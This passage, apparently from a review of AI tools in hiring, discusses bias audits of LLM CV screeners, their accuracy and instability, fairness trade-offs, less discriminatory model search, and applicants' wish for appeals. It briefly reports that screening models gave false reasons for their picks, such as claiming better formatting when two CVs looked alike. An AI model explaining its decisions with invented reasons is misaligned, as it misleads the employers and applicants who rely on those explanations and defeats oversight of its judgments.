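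By this measure, most recent models treat Black and white names more evenly than the average large employer did. The comparison is rough because a gap in percentage points depends partly on how many applicants get a yes. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models to avoid bias against minorities and at first overcorrected. They did not test this, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a change between generations. A preference for Black or female applicants is also disparate treatment, so an employer cannot dismiss it as a harmless error.

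An average difference near zero between groups can also hide unequal treatment. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work at the freelance marketplace Malt and used its data, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of made-up freelancers and projects. Skills and experience mattered most, and names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man made little difference on average. But the model weighted the same signs of competence differently depending on the group, so the same extra experience could raise scores more for one group than for another, even if their average scores were equal.

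### Can the models recognise the better candidate?

A model that picked people at random would pass any test for bias. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested accuracy and fairness together in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. For each of 186 job descriptions, they used AI to write a CV that met all the requirements. They made a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the employer's preferred qualifications, and a weaker one by removing the same number of required qualifications. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, they knew which CV in a pair was stronger.

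Nine models compared the pairs and could pick one CV or decline to choose. The table shows how often five of these models picked the better CV when Claude had written both. Claude's CVs were slightly harder to tell apart than Gemini's.

| | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
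| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

Most mistakes were failures to choose between CVs, and the typical model picked the weaker CV in only 7% of its errors. A recruiter could resolve the undecided cases, but an employer that forces the software to rank everyone loses that protection. The models tested are now more than a year old, and larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher. But accuracy fell by about nine points on average on real CVs that people had posted on Reddit.

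Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed in race or sex. The models should have declined to choose, but most picked an applicant in more than a tenth of cases. Some gave false reasons for their choice, such as better formatting when the two CVs looked alike. When a CV stated the applicant's group, for example through an award from a professional association for Black men, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and other groups in 24% on average. When the researchers required the models to choose, white men again did worst, though the differences were negligible for GPT-5.

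Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested newer models and measured how much the results change when the same model runs again, which most audits leave out. They used GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return a score directly instead of writing text. Each model scored 572 real CVs from 11 occupations seven times. The researchers then added a single line with a name, sex, ethnicity or region of origin and had the models score the CVs again. To measure accuracy, they used 1,759 other pairs of CVs and jobs already labelled "fit" or "not fit".

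| | JEV | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual top-five applicants who drop out in a typical rerun | 3% | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance of scoring a suitable CV above an unsuitable one | 63% | 65% | 64% | 52% |
| Cost per 1,000 CVs | $0.14 | $0.73 | $9.32 | Runs locally |

The added line had tiny effects. For JEV, the largest was 0.37 points out of 100, and no group's average rank moved by as much as half a place in pools of 41 to 65 people. The line had no statistically significant effect on the two GPT-6 models' scores or ranks, but their scores varied so much between runs that the test could have missed a bias as small as JEV's. Many published audits would not reveal this problem. Of 28 sets of results that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 gave a single figure with no margin of error.

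For an applicant, this instability may matter more than the bias. An applicant who was usually in GPT-6 Luna's top five had a 30% chance of being left out on any given run. Recruiters are inconsistent too. When all four recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study scored the same 100 interviews, their scores correlated at 0.66. Inconsistency is easier to fix in software, because an employer can run it repeatedly and rank applicants by their average score. At these prices, having GPT-6 Luna score 10,000 CVs seven times each would cost about $51.

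But averaging would not make the scores much more accurate. Even the best model put the suitable CV first only 65% of the time, close to the 62% that CV scores and basic facts achieved for junior jobs on micro1. Models can do far better on the pairs that Castleman and colleagues built, where one applicant has everything the other has and more. Real applicants have different strengths, and the "fit" labels may be wrong. Employers also can't infer accuracy from consistency, since Laya gave identical answers every time and was still barely better than guessing.

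### Applications written by the right AI

Now that many applicants write with AI, a screening model may also respond to which tool they used. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job. Nine of those models then scored the applications in 414,000 evaluations.

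When the evaluators saw only the cover letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. Once the evaluators also saw the CV, the top-scoring model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models still favoured their own letters, DeepSeek V4 Flash most of all, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

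Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split the 50 applicants for each job into a stronger and a weaker half, based on their CVs. In the worst case, the stronger half wrote their cover letters with Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger applicants lost their places on the shortlist because of the writing tool. About two more would have lost their places anyway, because adding letters changes the order of applicants with close scores.

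The evaluators rewarded letters that were easy to read and closely followed the wording of the job advert. These features explained almost all of the preferences, so the models do not seem to be reacting to a hidden signature. The researchers worry that people who cannot afford a subscription will lose out. That risk is probably smaller than the worst case suggests, since commercial chatbots also have free versions. People who write without AI may face a larger penalty. Pagan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred CVs they had written themselves to human-written ones 67–82% of the time. An employer can limit the problem by leaving cover letters out of the automated score, and would lose little because the letters have become so uninformative.

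### How bias gets into a tool

A tool trained on past hiring decisions can pick up the prejudices behind them. For example, a tool that Amazon later abandoned marked down women's CVs. But a tool can also be less biased than the people who trained it. Avery and colleagues tested one trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, and it scored women higher than the recruiters did. Using several raters may have evened out individual quirks, and the tool worked from transcripts, which don't reveal faces or accents.

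Bias can also enter through proxies, which are facts that stand in for a protected trait. Deleting the name from a CV still leaves the university, graduation year, clubs and career gaps. A developer can test how much these details reveal by training a second model to predict each applicant's sex from the data the screening tool uses. If its predictions are better than chance, the tool could treat men and women differently even when the data never state anyone's sex. Wilson and colleagues point out that this test shows only whether the data contain that information, and that an employer needs other measures to see whether it affects who gets selected.

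The wording of a job advert can itself affect a model's responses. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and recruiters reacting to adverts, some of which used coded exclusionary language. That language lowered scores by 0.73 points on a ten-point scale even when nobody's race was stated. Among the simulated job seekers, Black women and Black men showed the least interest in such adverts, both at about 6.8 out of 10. Models are not real job seekers, but the same sensitivity could affect a tool that matches people to adverts.

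Simply having a name on a CV can change how an AI model rates it, whatever group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to identical ones without. When a name was included, one Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job a lower rating, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A Claude model gave a well-qualified HR applicant a higher rating, whether the name was male or female. An employer that removes names from only some applications could therefore create an unfair difference unrelated to race or sex.

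### Why experiments with applicants and tests of models disagree

A name-swapping test and an experiment with real applicants measure different kinds of discrimination. Swapping names detects disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because everything except the name stays the same.

Suppose a tool ignores names but rejects everyone with a career gap, and 30% of women and 10% of men have one. A name-swapping test would find no bias. If men and women were otherwise equally likely to pass, the impact ratio for women would be 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. A model that slightly favors Black names could also reject Black applicants at a higher rate if it gives enough weight to expensive universities. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show how any of the models would affect a real pool of applicants.

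The experiment by Avery and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It used real applicants and counted who would have been shortlisted, but the women and men gave different answers. The gap in their scores could reflect better answers, a preference for the way women tend to phrase things, or both. To find out, a researcher would have to rewrite the same answers in different styles and check whether the scores changed. Swapping names would not help, because the tool never sees them.

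The two kinds of study also tested different products. The interview tool scores five specific answers against set criteria, while in most of the audits a general-purpose model gave an overall verdict on a CV. Good results for one do not carry over to the other, or even to the next version of the same model, as the change from GPT-3.5 to its successors shows. The audits also start with CVs already submitted, so they cannot count the women who dropped out rather than do a recorded interview.

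## Does fairer selection cost accuracy?

An employer with the best possible prediction of how each applicant will perform cannot make its shortlist more balanced without lowering the average predicted performance. Few employers predict that well, and many do it so poorly that a better method could find stronger workers and also exclude fewer people from any one group. Even when a more balanced shortlist does lower average predicted performance, a moderate change may lower it very little. Whether fairer selection reduces accuracy also depends on what the employer means by fairness, because common measures of it conflict.

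### Measures of fairness that conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examined a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to be arrested again. Critics had shown that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the same conflict arises in hiring.

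Suppose a score estimates the chance that an applicant would do the job well. The score is calibrated if, among people given an 80% chance, 80% do well in each group. It is balanced if good workers get the same average score whichever group they belong to, and people who would do badly do too. In this invented example, a tool gives 100 applicants from each group a calibrated score of either 80% or 20%:

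| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with a score of 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Applicants who would do well | 50 | 32 |
| Average score of those who would do well | 68% | 50% |
| Average score of those who would do badly | 32% | 24% |

An employer that interviews everyone with a score of 80% reaches 40 of the 50 good workers in group A but only 16 of the 32 in group B. This happens because the groups have different base rates (the share of people in each group who would do well).

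Redesigning the score cannot remove the conflict between calibration and balance. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, *m*. If good workers' scores average *p* and other workers' scores average *q*, then *mp* + (1 − *m*)*q* = *m*, or (1 − *m*)*q* = *m*(1 − *p*). Balance requires *p* and *q* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only with perfect prediction, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and balance can both hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Coming close to both requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to recruiters' estimates as much as to software.

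The theorem covers scores, which an employer still has to turn into decisions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibrated scores can still produce yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates, though this would usually require a different cut-off for each group. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, not calibration or error rates. In the example, the selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.4 even though the score is calibrated.

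### What each swap costs

The employer with 1,000 applicants and 100 interview places would have to change its selection rates. Its AI tool gave 85 places to group A and 15 to group B, and raising the impact ratio above 0.8 would require a split of 74 and 26. If the tool's score is the best available estimate of quality, interviewing anyone other than the 100 highest scorers lowers the average expected quality of the group.

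The swap that lowers the average score least replaces the lowest-scoring person selected from group A with the highest-scoring person rejected from group B. These two are on either side of the same cut-off, so their scores are almost identical and the average barely changes. The next swap removes a slightly higher-scoring person from group A and adds a slightly lower-scoring one from group B, so the gap between their scores is wider. Suppose this gap widens steadily from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations by the eleventh swap. The average gap is then 0.15, the 11 swaps lose 11 × 0.15 = 1.65 in total, and the average score of the 100 people selected falls by about 0.017 standard deviations.

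| Places for A and B | Impact ratio | Gap in the last swap | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 and 15 | 0.41 | None | None |
| 80 and 20 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 74 and 26 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| 70 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.031 |

The total loss of accuracy rises with the square of the number of swaps. The last four swaps, which raise the ratio from 0.82 to 1, reduce accuracy nearly as much as the first 11.

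The assumed gap of 0.3 is realistic. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the eleventh swap has a gap of 0.36 and the average falls by 0.020. On the same curves, choosing by score instead of by lottery raises the average by about 1.8 standard deviations, so reaching 0.82 gives up about 1% of the benefit of using the tool. The loss in actual performance is smaller because the score is an imperfect predictor. With a validity of 0.4, a fall of 0.017 in the score means a fall of about 0.007 standard deviations in performance. But the swaps matter a good deal to the 11 people from group A who lose their interviews.

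The conflict grows as employers become more selective. In an example from *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that summarises a 1994 paper by Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk, an employer selects half of the majority group, and a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between the groups' average scores is enough to break the four-fifths rule. If the employer selects only 10% of the majority, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.12.

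### Efficiency, representation and neutrality

According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, employers face a "fairness trilemma" because they cannot simultaneously choose the applicants with the best predicted performance, hire from each group in proportion to its share of applicants, and apply one rule to everyone. Achieving any two of these means giving up some of the third. The swaps above keep nearly all the efficiency and improve representation, but they don't apply one rule to everyone, since an applicant from group B can get an interview with a score that would mean rejection for someone from group A.

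Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions in general. Among all possible decision rules, they looked for those that no other rule could beat on both fairness and the decision-maker's own goal. For a wide range of fairness measures, these best rules set a separate cut-off for each group, applied to each person's estimated chance of success. Some fairness measures require an upper cut-off, which favours people with a lower chance of success over others in their own group. The performance lost to fairness under these best rules depends on the population, the fairness measure and what is at stake for each side, and a better algorithm cannot reduce it. In one example, a model arrived at group-specific cut-offs even without access to group membership.

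Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The lawful route is to change what the employer measures, or how much weight it gives each measurement, and then apply the new rule to everyone. For an employer that already makes the best use of its information, this will usually reduce accuracy more than the swaps in the table do, because it also reorders people within each group.

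The trilemma assumes, however, that the employer's predictions are as good as they can be. The essay's main example, Amazon's abandoned CV tool, does not meet that condition. The essay describes the tool as efficient and formally neutral because it made accurate predictions from the data it had, but those data recorded whom Amazon had hired, not who had done the job well. A tool that marks down CVs for signs that the applicant is a woman is neither clearly efficient nor clearly neutral, and removing that penalty might improve efficiency, representation and neutrality together. The trilemma is sound for an employer that has run out of such improvements, but it gives no reason to think that any particular employer has.

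### The diversity–validity dilemma

Personnel psychologists call this conflict the diversity–validity dilemma and have long looked for lawful ways to reduce it. De Soete, Lievens and Druart write in *Strategies for dealing with the diversity-validity dilemma in personnel selection* that some of the most valid selection methods also show large differences between ethnic groups. The usual example is a test of general mental ability, which measures reasoning. Rottman et al. (2023) write in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* that employers must choose between a diverse set of candidates and those most likely to succeed.

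That view relied on a famous 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the validity of ability tests at 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with job performance and 1 means a perfect one. Few other methods scored as high. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the 0.51 figure and many others were considerably too high.

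The mistake was in a statistical correction. Researchers can compare test scores with job performance only among people who have jobs. If the employer used the test to hire them, nearly all have high scores, and this narrow range makes the test look less predictive than it would be among applicants. Researchers therefore raise their estimate of how well the test predicts performance. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of it. Their scores covered close to the normal range, so a large adjustment exaggerated the test's predictive power.

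Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates beside the average gap between white and Black people's scores, in standard deviations:

| | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Questionnaire on past experience | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
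| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

A newer review of 113 studies from this century puts ability tests lower still, at 0.23. Structured interviews now rank first and also have one of the smaller gaps. Their lead over unstructured interviews shows how much validity an employer can gain just by asking everyone the same job-related questions and scoring the answers the same way.

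On the new estimates, ability tests add much less to validity. When Sackett and colleagues gave the ability test no weight in a combination of six common methods, the combination's validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, likewise found that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and greatly reduces adverse impact.

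They also found that an employer still has to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. The gaps in the table suggest why. If scores follow normal curves and an employer selects 10% of white applicants, selecting by ability test alone would give an impact ratio of about 0.19 for Black applicants. Selecting by structured interview alone would give about 0.65, still below 0.8. An employer can instead combine several methods and adjust their weights. *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact*, by De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, proposes a procedure for finding the weights that give the highest quality at each level of adverse impact. Machine learning can help with this search, but Zhang et al. (2023) concluded that it is likely to bring small improvements and unlikely to solve the problem.

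Some psychologists reject the new estimates. Critics have described conditions in which the upward correction is justified even for existing employees, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuing to use the tests. Sackett and colleagues accept that those conditions can occur but think they are too rare to apply to the average study. They still regard ability tests as the best available predictor for jobs that begin with long and expensive training. Average validity is also a weak guide to how well a method will work for any one employer, since the validity of structured interviews ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings.

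None of these figures comes from AI tools, for which Sackett and colleagues had no comparable body of evidence. They still matter for decisions about restraint, because AI interviews imitate structured interviews at lower cost. If AI interviews turn out to have similar validity and similarly small gaps between groups, an employer that bans them and returns to an ability test could lose both accuracy and diversity.

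### When dropping information backfires

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when it helps to remove a measurement on which one group scores lower. They define fairness as a small difference between two groups' error rates. In their model, a regulator controls what information an algorithm may use, and someone else designs the algorithm to be as accurate as possible.

If an algorithm may use group membership, banning any other useful information leaves every regulator who weighs accuracy against fairness worse off, whatever weight they give to each, because the algorithm can interpret the same fact differently for each group. A ban can be worthwhile for some regulators when the algorithm can't use group membership. Liang and colleagues apply this to university admissions, where dropping test scores may make sense only if the university cannot consider group membership.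 US employers face a similar restriction, so dropping a test is at least defensible for them.

In the model, accepting more errors for both groups to narrow the difference in their error rates could make sense only when the available information is much better for one group than for the other. An employer in that position might do better to collect new information. For example, if CVs reveal little about people who trained outside the usual universities, a work sample could improve predictions for those applicants.

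### Searching among equally good models

Suppose two models are each right about eight out of ten applicants but make different mistakes. The first wrongly rejects two people from group B, while the second wrongly rejects one from group A and one from group B. An employer using the first model could switch to the second and spread the errors more evenly without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives usually exist, and that a company will almost certainly find one with some effort unless its model is already the least discriminatory of all equally accurate models.

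Equally accurate models can make different predictions for a large share of people. In an example outside hiring, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes a competing model that gave 17% of people a different prediction. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that fairer models lost almost no accuracy in several areas of public policy.

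To search for a less discriminatory model, a developer sets a minimum accuracy and trains the model many times, varying the random starting point, the sample of data or the set of inputs. The developer discards the versions that fall below the minimum and keeps the one with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups. The final comparison must use data that played no part in the training. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that a rule can always be fitted to existing records so that it looks perfectly accurate and perfectly equal on them. They also prove that finding the best possible model can be computationally infeasible. But an employer only needs a better model than its current one, and in their tests random retraining sometimes reduced the disparity without reducing accuracy.

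Companies have complained that such a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The developer decides in advance what a given reduction in disparity is worth and what it costs to train another model. After each round, the method calculates an upper limit on the improvement that one more model is likely to bring, and the developer stops when this is worth less than the cost. On credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Hiring data may differ, but the search does not look expensive. Outsiders have a harder task because they usually lack the model and most of its training data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025)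 develops a test that can work with limited access to check whether a fairer alternative exists.

These gains in fairness without loss of accuracy are consistent with Wilms and Heitz. Their limit applies to rules that use the true chance of success, whereas real models learn from limited data and make avoidable errors. Retraining can redistribute those errors, but once an employer approaches the limit, further gains in fairness reduce accuracy. Searching for a fairer model also has limited effect if every version learns from the same flawed records.

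### When the measure of quality is biased

Calculations of how much fairer selection reduces accuracy are usually based on the assumption that the employer can recognise good work. But when supervisors' ratings or past hiring decisions are biased against group B, reproducing that bias raises a model's measured accuracy.

Biased ratings can make a gain in quality look like a cost. Suppose they have lowered group B's scores by 0.2 standard deviations relative to the quality of their work. The real gap between the two candidates in the eleventh swap is then 0.1, not 0.3, and the first seven swaps each replace a weaker worker with a stronger one. Moving from 85 and 15 places to 74 and 26 would raise the average quality of the shortlist by about 0.006 instead of lowering it by 0.017. If supervisors are instead lenient towards group B, the true cost is higher than the measured one.

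An employer can look for such bias by comparing hires from each group who scored just above the cut-off. If those from group B later do better on a measure that does not depend on supervisors' opinions, such as sales, the cut-off was too strict for them. Most employers would need several years of hiring to collect enough cases.

### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

A tool trained on past hires has little information about the kinds of applicants the employer rarely interviewed. If it recommends only people who resemble earlier successes, it never gets that information. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tests a screening model designed to avoid this problem. The test used 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected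 about 95% of applicants from the CV alone, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire.

The researchers compared two models, both trained on the 2016 and 2017 applications. The standard model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploration model added a bonus for uncertainty in that estimate, and the bonus was larger for people with unusual combinations of education, experience and other characteristics. Between two applicants with the same estimated chance, it chose the one whose estimate was less certain. Both models then worked through the applications from 2018 and early 2019, picking as many people as the recruiters had and updating their estimates after every 100 applicants.

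| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Compared with the recruiters, the exploration model more than doubled both the hire rate and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The standard model had a slightly higher hire rate than the exploration model but cut that share by more than half. There may still be some trade-off between the two models, but the five-point difference in hire rates is uncertain and had disappeared by the end of the period. An employer that compared only its recruiters with the standard model would wrongly conclude that improving hiring had to reduce diversity.

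The models' hire rates are estimates because many of the people they picked never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This would mislead if recruiters had noticed something that the data do not record, but two checks suggest otherwise. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' picks. The models also did better than recruiters among applicants who had interviews. When the exploration model and the recruiters' preferences disagreed about which of these applicants belonged in the top quarter, the company had hired 20% of the model's choices and 6% of the recruiters'.

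The exploration model used race and sex as inputs, which would create a legal risk in the United States. When the researchers removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the hire rate declined only modestly. The biggest change was in the Asian share, which rose from 43% to 63%, while the white share fell from 33% to 23%.

Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which made the standard model's choices match the mix of applicants. The estimated hire rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. This drop was larger than the one calculated earlier for the swaps, but the quota was unusually rigid. It applied to every batch of 100 applicants, from which the company interviewed about five, so the model had to pick roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong the batch was. A target spread over a whole year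 would probably lower the hire rate much less, though it would face the same legal objections.

No company has yet used the exploration model to choose real interviewees in a published trial. The study also defines quality as getting hired, so any bias among the company's interviewers would affect the results. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. Among the hired workers with usable data, those the models scored higher tended to have somewhat better ratings or more promotions, while those recruiters preferred were, if anything, less likely to earn top ratings.

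## What can be wrong with a decision that is accurate and unbiased?

An employer's hiring tool might predict performance well, pass every bias audit and have learned from honest records. Applicants could still complain that they got no explanation or chance to appeal, that no person considered them, that other employers use the same tool, or that applying is too burdensome. The complaint about shared tools is the hardest to dismiss, because a tool that misjudges someone can do so at every employer that uses it, though researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

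### Reasons and appeals

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that an employer wrongs people just by rejecting them for reasons nobody can understand. But they think an explanation can expose a prohibited reason such as race, show people what to improve, and let them correct false information. For example, US law requires lenders to explain why they refuse a loan, so an applicant refused because of a bankruptcy that never happened can point out the error.

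A perfect bias audit would make it less important to expose prohibited reasons, but applicants would still want to know what to improve and whether their file is correct. A tool that is accurate on average still makes mistakes about individuals. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only because one person took the trouble to look into it.

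Recruiters seldom give reasons either, and the reasons they do give may be wrong. Recruiters in the experiment by Avery and colleagues seemed to be swayed by the first answer. Such a recruiter might sincerely attribute a decision to a weak answer about teamwork when the real cause was a poor first answer. Castleman and colleagues found that language models also give false reasons. But an employer can change one fact in an application, run the software again and see whether the score changes. It cannot do that with a recruiter, so automation should make explanations easier to check.

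Huq, who writes mainly about government decisions, doubts that appeals are the best remedy for mistakes. Whether people appeal may be more closely linked to their wealth and social class than to whether the tool misjudged them, and a reviewer cannot easily tell true stories from invented ones. When an undeserving appeal succeeds, someone else may lose out. Huq would rather improve the tool for everyone, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The proposal is persuasive when a tool overlooks something that matters for many applicants, but it would help less in a case like Taylor's, where the mistake was about her alone. Letting people correct facts would also create fewer new errors than letting them reargue the whole decision.

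Job seekers want appeals all the same. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The features of each system varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people would choose it:

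| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A person reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
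| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Respondents gave the audit less than half as much weight as the appeal. They valued an appeal about as much when a tool wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%, even though three times as many would need one at the higher rate. This suggests that they didn't want appeals only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows them respect. Respondents may also have doubted that appeals work. The lowest error rate in the survey was 10%, so the results cannot show whether people would care about appealing against a nearly perfect tool. The survey also presented appeals as having no drawbacks, although real ones take time.

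### A claim to be judged by a person

Some people believe that a machine should not decide anyone's livelihood, however good its judgement. European data protection law partly reflects this view. Huq examined four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found none sufficient: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harm to society. People already choose the data and goals of every tool, so Huq thinks such a right concerns when a person gets involved, most plausibly after the machine has produced its answer.

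The appeal to dignity depends on people showing more respect than machines do. Huq points out that someone judged by a person may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who may rush the decision or dislike them. Some people would find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which advocates of automation tend to overlook. A recruiter might, for instance, decide that an applicant who spent three years nursing a parent deserves a chance despite a weaker record. Losing that kind of judgment to automation matters if recruiters often exercise it, but a recruiter who skims hundreds of CVs has little opportunity to.

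What applicants want depends on what the AI does. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of those who made a choice picked an AI interviewer, but a person still decided whom to hire. Wang and colleagues asked about the decision itself, and their respondents valued a human role as much as a large cut in errors. Those respondents only slightly preferred AI that makes suggestions to AI that screens people out first, although a person might never see the screened-out applications. Many job seekers may therefore want a person in charge without insisting that a person read every application.

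Applicants may also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to dignity. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Those who learned that AI would match them with employers were about a quarter less likely to participate than those who expected human matching or heard nothing about the method. The researchers were studying how AI affects the competition that job seekers expect, so some people may have stayed away because they expected more rivals.

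These preferences may not last. Huq suggests that what feels dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) argues that people may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. Even then, people could still resent unequal access to human judgement. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites get human judgement and everyone else gets a machine. An employer that recruits executives over dinner but sends warehouse applicants to a chatbot treats the two groups differently, even if the chatbot judges well.

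### When many employers use the same tool

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says this happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own tools.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all use the same tool with the same pass mark, anyone it wrongly rejects is rejected by all ten, so the chance is 30%.

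| Employers applied to | All reject, independent errors | All reject, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 30% |

Good candidates receive an average of three wrongful rejections from the ten employers, whether the employers make independent errors or share a tool. Independent errors spread these rejections across many candidates, while with the shared tool all ten employers reject the same 30% of good candidates and none of the rest. A bias audit could miss this because the 30% might come equally from every group.

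Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary rejections are wrong when most employers reject the same people. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. If most employers applied the same rule, some people would lose access to work, and a harm that serious needs a justification. An accurate tool serves the employer's interests, though that may not be justification enough. A tool that has learned an accidental pattern doesn't even do that. It might, for example, reject everyone from Williams College because the few graduates in its training data happened to be poor employees.

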